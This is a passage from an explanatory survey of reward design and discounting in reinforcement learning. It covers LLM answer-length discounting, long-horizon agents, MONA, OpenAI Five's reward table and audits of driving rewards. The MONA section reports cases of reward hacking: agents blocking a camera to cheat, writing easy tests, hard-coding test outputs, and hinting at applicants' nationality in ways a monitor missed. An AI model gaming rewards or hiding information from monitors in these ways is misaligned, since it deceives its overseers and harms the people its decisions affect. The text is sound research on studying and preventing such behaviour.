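| Model and test set | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, undiscounted | Tokens, discounted | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 | 22% |
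| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 | 22% |
| Phi-4, MINERVA | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 | 43% |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, OLYMPIAD | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 | 14% |

The GSM8K and MATH results are averages over three training runs, so they are fairly reliable. On AMC 2023, a small set of contest problems, discounting raised the accuracy of both larger models by about 10 points, but a few problems can produce a change of that size. Ayoub and colleagues selected discount factors that had preserved training accuracy, which partly explains the similar test accuracy. They also sometimes let discounted models write more answers per problem to make up for the shorter answers, and the extra answers may improve learning by themselves.

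They trained Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K with 1 − γ between 0 and 0.0000005 to see where accuracy starts to fall. Lower discount factors shortened the answers but could reduce accuracy, even though a correct answer of 1,000 tokens still keeps 99.95% of its reward at the lowest discount factor. That discount factor is 200 times closer to 1 than 0.9999 is.

Such tiny differences can matter, probably because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Suppose all four answers in a group are correct, with 200, 400, 600 and 800 reasoning tokens. Without discounting, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. With 1 − γ = 0.0000005, the rewards are 0.9999, 0.9998, 0.9997 and 0.9996, and subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation gives advantages of about 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. The constant ε in the denominator shrinks these advantages (an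 ε of 0.0001 would nearly halve them), but they still push the model substantially toward shorter answers.

If only one of the four answers is correct, its advantage barely depends on its length. Wrong answers earn 0 however long they are. The pressure for brevity is therefore strongest on problems the model already solves reliably, where writing less is least risky. Unlike discounting, a per-token penalty on every answer would also favour short wrong answers over long wrong ones, though Ayoub and colleagues describe discounting as equivalent to a small per-token penalty.

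Ayoub and colleagues warn that, with discounting, the model may learn to stop early and forget how to reason if the policy changes too quickly. They guard against this by penalising differences from a recent copy of the model, which they update periodically. The penalty slows the change, but answers could still gradually become too short.

### More steps with the same decision rules

A designer can also shorten the horizon by changing the task so that it takes fewer steps. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the number of steps by comparing tasks that have the same decision rules and reasoning but require different numbers of actions. Requiring more actions was enough to make training severely unstable. According to the *horizon length* entry in labindex, an unofficial index of research, performance could collapse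 altogether, and the main model was Qwen3-1.7B, with further tests on a 4-billion-parameter model.

Kim and colleagues attribute the instability to exploration and credit assignment. Much as in the maze with twenty forks, if every step has to be right and mistakes are independent, the chance of success is the accuracy per step raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 45 steps |
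|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.9% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 10% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 64% |

Long tasks also make failures less informative. A failed attempt at a 20-step puzzle may contain 19 correct moves, and an algorithm that assigns a single advantage value to the whole attempt makes all 20 moves less likely.

Kim and colleagues shortened the horizon in two ways, and both made training more stable in Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. One way let the model combine several steps into a "macro action", such as filling in four Sudoku cells in one turn. According to WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary by a literature-search service, letting the model choose how many steps to combine worked better than fixing the number.

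Combining steps into fewer turns helps if every turn carries its own risk of error, such as misreading the board or formatting a move incorrectly. With a 2% risk per turn, the model avoids such errors in 67% of attempts that take 20 turns and 90% of attempts that take 5. Combining steps doesn't help if the only source of error is the choice of digit, because the model still has to get all 20 cells right.

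Their other method was to divide the task into subgoals, for example completing one 3×3 box of the Sudoku. This is partial credit, and it needs the same care as any checkpoint. If the checker compares the box with the puzzle's solution, it rewards real progress. If it only checks that the box contains each digit once, the model can earn the reward with a box that makes the rest of the puzzle impossible to solve.

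Neither method lowers the discount factor, so distant rewards keep their weight, as they do with the longer returns that Park and colleagues used for robots.

### Does training on short tasks carry over to long ones?

Kim and colleagues found that models trained with shorter horizons did better on longer versions of the task, an effect they call horizon generalisation. According to WisPaper, a model trained on Sudokus with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve some with 45. A puzzle with 45 empty cells becomes one with 30 after 15 correct moves, so if those moves require no new techniques, the model only needs higher accuracy per step. WisPaper also reports that the models struggled when a puzzle required a technique they hadn't seen in training.

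In other tasks, later steps are harder. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) describes tasks of 4, 8 or 16 steps in which the results of earlier steps accumulate. After supervised training on correct examples of the four-step tasks, Qwen3-1.7B completed all of them, but only 25% of the eight-step tasks and none of the sixteen-step ones. Even when all the earlier steps were correct, its accuracy beyond the fourth step was only 68.8% in the eight-step tasks and 50.4% in the sixteen-step ones.

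These figures explain most of the failure. Four perfect steps followed by four with an accuracy of 68.8% each give a success rate of 22%, close to the 25% observed. For the sixteen-step tasks, the same calculation gives 0.03%. The model had learned the early steps thoroughly, but its accuracy on them did little to predict its accuracy on later steps. The experiment isn't a direct test of Kim and colleagues' result, because it used supervised training and the longer tasks also involved more accumulated material.

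*h1* (2025) suggests training on short chains of problems first and then on longer ones. Its theoretical model includes a skill for each depth that training on shorter chains cannot improve, so the language model eventually has to practise at full length. Training on short chains first makes the early steps reliable, which lets the language model reach the later steps often enough to learn from them. Under the theory's assumptions, training at full length from the start needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the chain, and the gradual approach avoids this. *h1* also proves that, in this theoretical model, the gradual approach is equivalent to rewarding every step. Partial credit can therefore have the same effect as a temporarily shorter horizon, if the designer can tell which steps are correct.

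### How many turns an agent should take

With an undiscounted reward for success, an agent gains nothing from finishing quickly. In Sudoku experiments in *Agentic ESOpt* (2026), agents trained with GRPO gradually took more turns than the puzzles required. Agents trained by a different method, which randomly changes the model's parameters and scores each change by the outcome of whole attempts, stayed close to the minimum number of turns. The paper cautions that these results don't fully prove what caused the difference.

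A per-turn discount would penalise the extra turns directly. At γ = 0.95, solving a 15-move puzzle in 15 turns keeps 46% of the reward, while taking 45 turns keeps only 10%. VeRPO, the method for programming problems described earlier, applies a discount for each extra attempt, but its published comparisons don't separate the effect of the discount from that of the rest of the method. Two other experiments varied how long the agent could act, or the length of the examples it learned from. These changes are related to discounting but don't reduce the reward for slow success.

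*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained web agents to imitate their own successful attempts. Agents with a 20-step limit at first learned to go back or click random links, because these actions often appeared in attempts that eventually succeeded. This slowed learning, but the agents recovered after several rounds of training. The longer limit still gave better results on websites that required exploration, though it made little difference on simpler sites. The paper therefore recommends changing the limit during training.

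*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares command-line agents trained with horizons labelled 4K, 8K, 12K and 16K. The 4K agents tended to give up too early, while the 16K agents often carried on after they had a working solution, sometimes breaking it while trying to fix a minor formatting issue. On one text-editing task, the 8K agent succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts, averaging 13 rounds, and the 16K agent succeeded in 3 of 8, averaging 23. Eight attempts are too few to establish a difference in success rate. The 16K agent's persistence helped on tasks that required recovery from errors, and a single per-turn discount would discourage persistence there as well as where it is wasteful.

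### MONA: no lookahead, with an overseer's approval

An agent with γ = 0 per turn ignores everything that happens after its current turn. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, used this to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, such as blocking a camera now in order to cheat later. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Because the agent doesn't look ahead, an overseer judges how promising each step is, and the agent trains on

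reward for the step = rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward from the task and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the agent's prospects. The overseer can be a person, another model or a rule written in advance.

MONA therefore combines extreme discounting with partial credit. The discount factor is zero between turns, although all the tokens within a turn share its reward. The approval is partial credit because it rewards steps that look useful before the task is complete. Without it, the agent would have no reason to do preparatory work. If the discount factor were above zero, the agent could seek out situations where it can keep collecting approval, which is the same danger that arises when value is treated as reward.

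The formula is almost the same as the one Cheng and colleagues use when their agent relies entirely on a heuristic to estimate future rewards. Cheng and colleagues gradually restore the original task because they trust its reward, while Farquhar and colleagues keep the horizon short because they don't trust the reward in their setting.

The experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, two with Gemini 1.5 Flash and one with a simple agent on a grid. Ordinary reinforcement learning used the same rewards but let later rewards influence earlier steps.

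| Environment | Intended behaviour | What ordinary reinforcement learning taught |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Write good tests, then a program that solves the problem | Write tests that are easy to pass |
| Loan applications | Remove the applicant's nationality from a summary, then decide from the summary | Hint at nationality through the wording |
| Boxes on a grid | Push one box into a hole | Block the camera, then push in both boxes |

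In the programming environment, the agent wrote tests and then a program. A judge scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but ignored how much of the problem they covered. The next reward was the share of these tests that the program passed. Suppose simple tests score 0.9 and the program then passes all of them, while thorough tests score 0.95 and the program passes 60%. Ordinary training favours the simple tests, with a total of 1.9 against 1.55. MONA trains the agent's test writing on the first score alone, 0.9 against 0.95, so the agent gains nothing by making the next step easier. In the experiment, MONA's agents earned less training reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

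In the loan data, the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of their cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The agent given ordinary training made better decisions than should have been possible without using nationality, though a monitor found almost no mentions of it. In one example, the agent described the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality label sharply reduced this agent's accuracy, but not that of MONA's agents.

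The monitor probably didn't cause the agent to hide the information. Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still used hints. They think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that later rewards can teach an agent to pass hidden information forward, but weaker evidence about how agents respond to monitoring.

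The grid experiment also tested horizons between no lookahead and full lookahead. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. The agent therefore gains from blocking the camera only if it can plan far enough ahead to collect a reward for each box. With accurate approval, an agent with no lookahead pushed in one box as intended, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. With noisy approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without the hack, but a designer who couldn't recognise the hack would have no obvious way to find that horizon.

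The approval in this test came from the values of a policy that already behaved as intended. The test therefore shows how MONA responds to random errors in a good overseer's judgement, but gives less evidence about consistent errors, such as failing to see why a harmful step is dangerous.

### What the overseer has to get right

Under MONA, the overseer has to judge a step without seeing what it leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tested an alternative in the loan environment. After each summary, a frozen copy of a model completed the task, and the quality of its decision served as approval. The agent again learned to hint at nationality, and the frozen model used the hints. Using step rewards estimated from completed solutions, like those of Singh and colleagues, would have the same effect under MONA, because they let outcomes influence the reward again, which MONA is meant to prevent.

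Relying only on the overseer's foresight can make an agent miss good strategies. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that expert observers took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to discover such a move, because the overseer wouldn't have approved it in advance. MONA can still perform better than imitation, since judging a good step may be easier than thinking of one. In early 2025 they considered MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended improving monitoring first.

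MONA also doesn't stop reward hacking within a single step. In the programming environment, the agent could still hard-code the expected outputs of its own tests. It also has an incentive to make a step look better to the overseer than it is. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model may still pursue a long-term scheme after the incentive for it is removed, since it may have learned such behaviour elsewhere. Ngo had already questioned myopic training in 2020 because a model may learn to plan and optimise internally.

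The length of a step therefore matters. If a step is a single command, the overseer may not be able to tell what the command is for. If a step is a turn of 10,000 tokens, the agent can carry out a whole scheme within it, and the zero discount factor between turns does not prevent this. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately.

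## What practitioners do: training reports, audits and studies of designers

Most of the experiments described so far changed one choice and held the others constant. Designers of working systems have to choose the reward, the discount factor and the algorithm together, often without the time or money to test each one. A training report describes choices that produced a successful agent, but it seldom compares them with alternatives. An audit of published rewards can count how many contain a given mistake, but not measure how much it harmed the trained agents. Researchers who watch designers at work can see how mistakes arise, but usually only in a small task.

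### OpenAI Five: a reward for almost everything

In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, beat the world champions 2–0 in a best-of-three match. Its training combined partial credit, reward shaping and heavy discounting. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) documents all three in unusual detail.

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes collect gold and experience, fight each other and try to destroy the ancient, a building in the other team's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five acted every 0.133 seconds, or about 20,000 times per game. Its designers wanted to maximise the chance of beating professional players, but they trained it on the following rewards.

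| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Change in the ancient's health, over its full range | 5 | Team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team |
| Destroying a tower, by tier (1 to 4) | 2.25, 3, 4.5, 2.25 | Team |
| Destroying a shrine | 2.25 | Team |
| Unlocking the strongest computer-controlled troops | 4 | Team |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives a hero | 5 | Team |
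| Losing the courier, which carries items | −2 | Team |
| Dying | −1 | Hero |
| Gaining 100 experience points | 0.2 | Hero |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | Hero |
| Spending 100 gold without using the courier | 0.06 | Hero |
| Change in health, over its full range | 2 | Hero |
| Change in mana (magical energy), over its full range | 0.75 | Hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Hero |
| Landing the killing blow on a minor unit | −0.16 | Hero |
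| Denying the enemy such a kill | 0.15 | Hero |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | Hero |

The penalties for kills correct for double counting, because a kill also brings gold and experience, which have rewards of their own. With the penalty, a killing blow on a minor unit still earns about 0.4 in total.

Health mattered more when a hero was close to death. A hero with a fraction x of its full health scored (x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴)/2, and changes in this score determined the reward. Falling from full health to three quarters lowers the score by 0.13, while falling from one quarter to zero lowers it by 0.47.

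Heroes become much stronger during a game, so the later stages produce far more reward than the opening. To stop the agent from learning mainly about the later stages, Berner and colleagues multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6^(t/10), where t is the game time in minutes. A barracks is worth 6 in the table, more than the 5 for victory, but after 45 minutes it is worth only 0.6.

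They also subtracted the average reward of the opposing heroes from each hero's reward, because Dota 2 is a zero-sum game. If one hero gains 100 gold, it earns a reward of 0.6 and each of its five opponents loses 0.12. This reduces the incentive to collect bonuses instead of finishing the game. Two evenly matched teams that only gathered gold would earn no net reward, although a team that gathered it faster than its opponents could still earn more reward by prolonging the game.

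A further adjustment, called team spirit, determined how much the heroes shared their rewards. If a hero earned ρ and the team's average was ρ̄, the hero received

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄.

Suppose one hero earns 1 and its four teammates earn nothing. At τ = 0.3, that hero receives 0.76 and the others 0.06 each, while at τ = 1 all five receive 0.2. Sharing encourages teamwork but makes it harder for a hero to tell which of its actions earned the reward. The designers therefore began with τ = 0.3 and raised it to 1 during training. In separate small runs, training without sharing worked best at first, but τ = 0.5 soon overtook it.

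Berner and colleagues describe the reward as loosely modelled on potential-based shaping, but add that "the guarantees therein do not apply here". The table shows why. A hero keeps the reward for gold after spending or losing the gold, whereas it would lose that reward under a potential based on its current gold. The bonuses don't include the discount factor, and nothing cancels the remaining potential when the game ends. The weighting by game time also stops gains and losses from cancelling exactly, because the reward for gaining health early in the game is slightly larger than the penalty for losing the same health later.

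The team wrote the reward at the start of the project, using its knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes afterwards. It made one of these changes because the agents had learned to move as a group of five in a single lane, which won fights but left the resources in the other lanes uncollected. The designers assigned heroes to lanes at random and introduced a penalty for leaving them. The penalty was 0.15 per second, so a minute in the wrong lane at the start of a game added up to 9, more than the reward for winning. A later test of early training found that the lane assignments had made little difference.

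### Lengthening the horizon

Berner and colleagues measured the agent's horizon in seconds of game time:

H = T/(1 − γ),

where T is the 0.133 seconds between actions. The horizon of 180 seconds that they used in many experiments corresponds to γ = 0.99926. They round this to 0.9993, which on its own would give about 190 seconds. The next table shows how much weight a later reward has at each of the horizons they used.

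| Horizon | γ per step | Weight of a reward 10 minutes away | Weight of a victory 45 minutes away | Where they used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.9978 | 0.00005 | Practically zero | Start of the main run |
| 180 seconds | 0.9993 | 0.04 | 0.0000003 | Start of a second run |
| 360 seconds | 0.9996 | 0.19 | 0.0006 | End of the second run |
| 840 seconds | 0.9998 | 0.49 | 0.04 | End of the main run |
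| 1 hour | 0.99996 | 0.85 | 0.47 | Test with a win-or-lose reward |

At 180 seconds, discounting is so steep that the reward for winning has almost no influence on how the agent opens the game. The agent has to learn its opening from the partial credit it gets for gold, health and buildings, and it can learn to open well only to the extent that these rewards reflect what wins games.

To test longer horizons, the researchers continued training a skilled agent, first trained with a 180-second horizon, using different discount factors. Agents with longer horizons beat the original agent more often, up to the longest horizons tested (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains shrank. This fits the theory that an agent can use a longer horizon once it has more data. The researchers started from a skilled agent because they expected only skilled agents to plan long-term, so the experiment doesn't show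 how an agent would do if trained with a 12-minute horizon from the start.

The main run ended with a horizon of 840 seconds, which may have been longer than necessary. After the match, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of the software. Its horizon increased from 180 to 360 seconds, and it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five after training with about a fifth of the computing power. Berner and colleagues concluded that the main run's later increase from 360 to 840 seconds had not been important.

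They also trained an agent with a reward only for winning or losing and a horizon of one hour. To their surprise, it consistently beat a program with hand-written rules. It reached a rating of 155 on their skill scale, compared with about 100 for the hand-written program and 254 for the agent that beat the world champions. An 8-point difference corresponds to winning about 80% of games. The agent rewarded only for the result learned much more slowly than one with the shaped reward and played the opening less effectively, but it learned to coordinate fights near the end of the game.

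This test was small and changed both the reward and the horizon, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the shaped reward. The result is also less surprising because the agent trained mostly against itself. One side wins every completed game, so even a beginner wins often. As in the maze where the agent has to pick up a key, the difficulty is finding out which of thousands of actions caused the win. A win-or-lose reward would be much harder to learn from if the beginner had to beat professionals.

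While investigating a software problem, a team member set 128 of the agent's learned parameters to zero. The modified agent won about 55% of its games against the unmodified one, but its shaped reward was about the same. The researchers think training had missed this improvement because it didn't raise the reward.

Despite the detailed records, OpenAI Five was not a controlled experiment. Training cost too much for the team to test every choice, and they kept many details for historical reasons or because of preliminary results. Shortly before a tournament in August 2018, where OpenAI Five lost both of its games, the team repeatedly changed the learning rate by hand in search of a last-minute improvement. The graph of those changes looked like a city skyline, so they began to call this kind of frantic searching "designing skyscrapers".

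### An audit of rewards for self-driving cars

OpenAI Five had a clear true objective, winning the game, whereas driving has no agreed measure of success. A good trip depends on safety, time, comfort, fuel, the law and the interests of people outside the car, and a designer has to combine them into one number. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined how researchers had done this in 19 papers. They included every paper on the subject they could find at leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from respected venues devoted to driving. They studied ten in depth and wrote to the researchers to fill in missing details.

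"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" presents eight checks for finding flaws in a reward function. Most of them don't require a trained agent, but the check for loopholes involves watching what trained agents do.

| Check | What the audit found |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include unsafe shaping? | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping; none of the 8 of these studied in depth discussed a guarantee of safety |
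| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | None of the 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Can the agent exploit a loophole? | No blatant cases, but at least one subtle one |
| Does it leave out an outcome that matters? | Passenger comfort is a typical omission |
| Does it count an outcome twice? | Separate penalties for collisions and repairs would overlap |
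| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process had done so |
| Is the published description complete? | Only 1 of 10 papers gave the full details |

Knox and colleagues treat a failure on any of the first four checks as a flaw in the reward, and a failure on the others as a warning. They give examples of missing and duplicated outcomes but didn't count how often these occurred.

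The shaping terms rewarded driving habits, such as staying in the middle of the lane, steering straight or overtaking, instead of results. These habits can be wrong in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Of the eight papers studied in depth that used shaping, only two acknowledged it and only one discussed its drawbacks. That paper's designers noticed that their racing agent stayed near the centre of the track even when another line was faster, because their reward encouraged it to.

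Knox and colleagues tested how the reward functions in ten papers rank a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination against a car that never leaves its parking space. They added up the rewards without discounting, which they consider the proper measure for trips that end. They couldn't do the calculation for one paper, and in seven of the other nine the car that crashed earned more reward.

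In one widely used driving simulator, for example, the reward gave 1 for every metre of progress and subtracted at most 0.00002 for collision damage, according to the audit. A car that crashed halfway along a one-kilometre route would therefore earn about 500, even with the maximum penalty, while a parked car would earn nothing.

A reward that fails this test won't necessarily train a car to crash on purpose. In another of the papers, the car received a penalty of 100 for hitting a pedestrian and, every tenth of a second, a reward equal to its speed in kilometres per hour. At 30 kilometres per hour, it would offset the penalty in a third of a second. But the collision also ended the episode and all further reward, so a car that could avoid the collision would earn more by doing so. The flaw is that the car earns more by setting out on a trip that is certain to end in a crash than by staying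 parked.

### How much risk a reward accepts

Two of the nine rewards passed the first test, so Knox and colleagues applied a stricter one. They calculated the probability of success p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

If the actual chance of success is higher than p, the reward favours driving.

One of these two rewards was for crossing a junction with a restricted view. The agent lost 0.01 every 0.2 seconds, lost 10 for a collision and gained 1 for getting across. If the time limit is 20 seconds and a safe crossing takes 5, staying still earns −1, a successful crossing 0.75 and a crash halfway about −10.1. Crossing and staying still have the same expected reward when the probability of a safe crossing is about 0.84, so the reward favours crossing even if almost one attempt in six ends in a crash. The collision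 penalty would have to be about 175,000 instead of 10 to favour crossing only when fewer than one attempt in 100,000 ends in a crash.

The audit converted these thresholds into kilometres per collision and compared them with human accident rates. Even the most cautious reward function gave a higher reward for driving than for not driving to a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The human figure is a rough estimate, and one of the nine papers was about a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply. But the conclusion would hold even if the comparison were off by a factor of 100.

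Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty low. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so with a realistic penalty it may correctly learn not to drive and so never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves, or starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well. Either approach leaves the final reward correct.

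Partial credit for progress causes a different problem. A natural choice is to reward the car for the share of the route it completes. A car that always stops halfway averages 0.5 per trip, the same as one that reaches the destination half the time and otherwise doesn't start. Most passengers would prefer the second car, because when it fails they can make other arrangements before leaving home.

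Knox and colleagues suggest measuring all outcomes in money, so that designers can add them without inventing weights. Governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million per life in 2020. Designers would still have to estimate what passengers and bystanders would pay for less tangible benefits such as comfort.

### The default discount factor

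The audit also lists the discount factor and time step for most of the ten papers, which is enough to calculate how far ahead each of those agents looked.

| Task | Time per step | γ | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | 0.1 seconds | 1 | Unlimited |
| Urban driving, first example | 0.1 seconds | 0.9 | 1 second |
| Racing game | 0.033 seconds | 0.99 | 3.3 seconds |
| Crossing a junction | 0.2 seconds | 0.99 | 20 seconds |
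| Urban driving, second example | 0.4 seconds | 0.99 | 40 seconds |
| Urban driving with a separate planner | About 1 second | 0.99 | About 100 seconds |
| Choosing lanes in traffic | 2 seconds | 0.99 | 200 seconds |

Eight of the ten papers used γ = 0.99 (in one case, the lead researcher only suspected this), but the corresponding horizons in the table range from about 3 seconds to more than 3 minutes. The choice of 0.99 looks more like a convention than a decision about how far ahead a driver needs to look. In the first urban example, a car travelling at 40 kilometres per hour covers only 11 metres within its effective horizon, and a collision three seconds away carries about 4% of its full weight. Readers can't calculate these figures if a paper gives γ but not the time step.

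All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards described much the same process. They began with a weighted sum, trained an agent, looked at its behaviour and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied. This may explain why the audit found no blatant loopholes, since the designers would have noticed them and changed the reward. But this process only shows that a reward works with one algorithm and one length of training. If the designers later train an agent for longer, it may find a loophole that agents in the shorter runs did not.

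The audit covers research papers published by 2020, mostly about simulated cars, so it can't show what companies use on public roads. The researchers arbitrarily chose the ten papers they studied more closely, and had to judge for themselves what counted as shaping. But *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly argued that driving research still put too little emphasis on reward design.

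### Rewards that fit only one algorithm

Booth and colleagues tested whether trial and error produces rewards that depend on the training set-up. They used a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry at any step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step and has to go to the water to drink. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the true score is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

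A reward function in this task assigns a number to each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The true score assigns them 0, 0, 1 and 1. The researchers excluded combinations that obviously favoured drinking over eating, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates. They also used Q-learning and three neural-network algorithms (PPO, A2C and DDQN) to test 107 reward functions written by people.

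For each pair of settings, they ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores and compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The last column shows (1 + τ)/2, which, ignoring ties, is the share of pairs of rewards that both rankings put in the same order.

| Settings compared | Number of rewards | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
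|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 50% |
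| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |

The ranking of two rewards under one setting is therefore a poor predictor of their ranking under another. A designer who compares two rewards at γ = 0.8 and then trains the final agent at γ = 0.99 might do little better than chance at picking the better one.

Chance explains part of this, because scores from ten agents are noisy, and noise weakens the correlation between two rankings even if the rewards are equally good in both settings. Booth and colleagues therefore repeated the most extreme cases many more times. With the reward −1, −1, −1, 0.1, agents avoided hunger on roughly 47 of the 200 steps per episode at γ = 0.8, but on about 6 at γ = 0.99. These are averages over 1,000 training runs, so noise can't account for the difference.

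This may be because the agent loses 1 on almost every step. An endless series of such losses adds up to a discounted total of −5 at γ = 0.8 and −100 at γ = 0.99. If the agent's value estimates start near zero, they have to fall twenty times as far at γ = 0.99 to become accurate.

The choice of algorithm can matter as much. With the reward −0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, agents trained with DDQN avoided hunger on about 46 steps per episode, while those trained with A2C almost never did. In 30 further runs, the gap narrowed to roughly 28 steps against 3 but was still statistically significant. Some narrowing was to be expected, because the researchers had picked this reward for its extreme first results.

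The best reward also differed for every pair of discount factors and learning rates, and for five of the six pairs of algorithms. The exception was PPO and A2C, which both did best with the true score as the reward.

Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it beats an alternative in the setting where the designer tested it but loses to that alternative across a wider range of settings. Overfitted rewards make comparisons between algorithms unreliable. If researchers tune a reward while developing a new algorithm and then use it to test an older one, the older algorithm may lose because the reward doesn't suit it. When they remove part of an algorithm to find out whether that part helps, the reduced version can lose for the same reason.

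### Thirty experts and a simple task

The researchers also asked 24 practitioners how they had designed their most recent reward, and 92% said they had used trial and error. They then watched 30 people from four US research universities design rewards. The participants had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Seventeen were doctoral students, one was a postdoctoral researcher, five were master's students and seven were advanced undergraduates.

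Each participant had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty while thinking aloud. They received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 worked with a six-by-six grid and struggled, so the researchers gave the other 18 a four-by-four grid.

Booth and colleagues checked each final reward by computing the best policy under it and measuring how well that policy did on the true score. This separates a faulty reward from an agent that hasn't learned enough. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 still did when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of the participants had written a reward that was wrong for at least one layout of the task.

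One participant ranked the states from best to worst as neither hungry nor thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and both, and gave them rewards of 1, 0.3, −0.35 and −1. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking sounds sensible.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, and the agent is lucky enough not to get thirsty on the way. It earns 0.3 on each of the nine steps there, then 1 per step for about ten steps of eating. Once it gets thirsty, it walks the nine steps back hungry and thirsty, at −1 per step. The total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step. An agent that keeps drinking earns up to 0.3 per step, and would still average 0.17 if it spent one step in ten thirsty.

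The participant had given partial credit for a means (not being thirsty) and made it so valuable that the agent pursued it instead of the end. Booth and colleagues found that participants wrote invalid rewards mainly because they paid too little attention to how rewards accumulate. Twenty-five of the 30 participants (83%) described choosing rewards by judging how good each state was, but only 30% mentioned that the agent adds rewards up over time. Knox and Stone had found a similar habit in people who trained agents by praise and blame, but the participants in Booth's study were supposed to know how the algorithms work.

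Of the designers, 97% used shaping, even though every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone. They tried about four rewards on average, and often kept changing a reward that already described the task correctly.

Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted it, by the researchers' measure. This figure is less convincing than the one for invalid rewards. The researchers retrained agents on every reward a participant had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms, and counted the final choice as overfitted if an earlier reward beat it by at least 20,000 points with any of the three. That margin is only 4 steps per episode, and if a participant had rejected several rewards, each had a chance to exceed it by luck. The test also didn't use the participant's own algorithm settings,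 so it can't show whether a reward fitted those settings too closely or was simply worse. But in some cases the difference was far above the threshold. One participant rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN in favour of one that scored 1,031.

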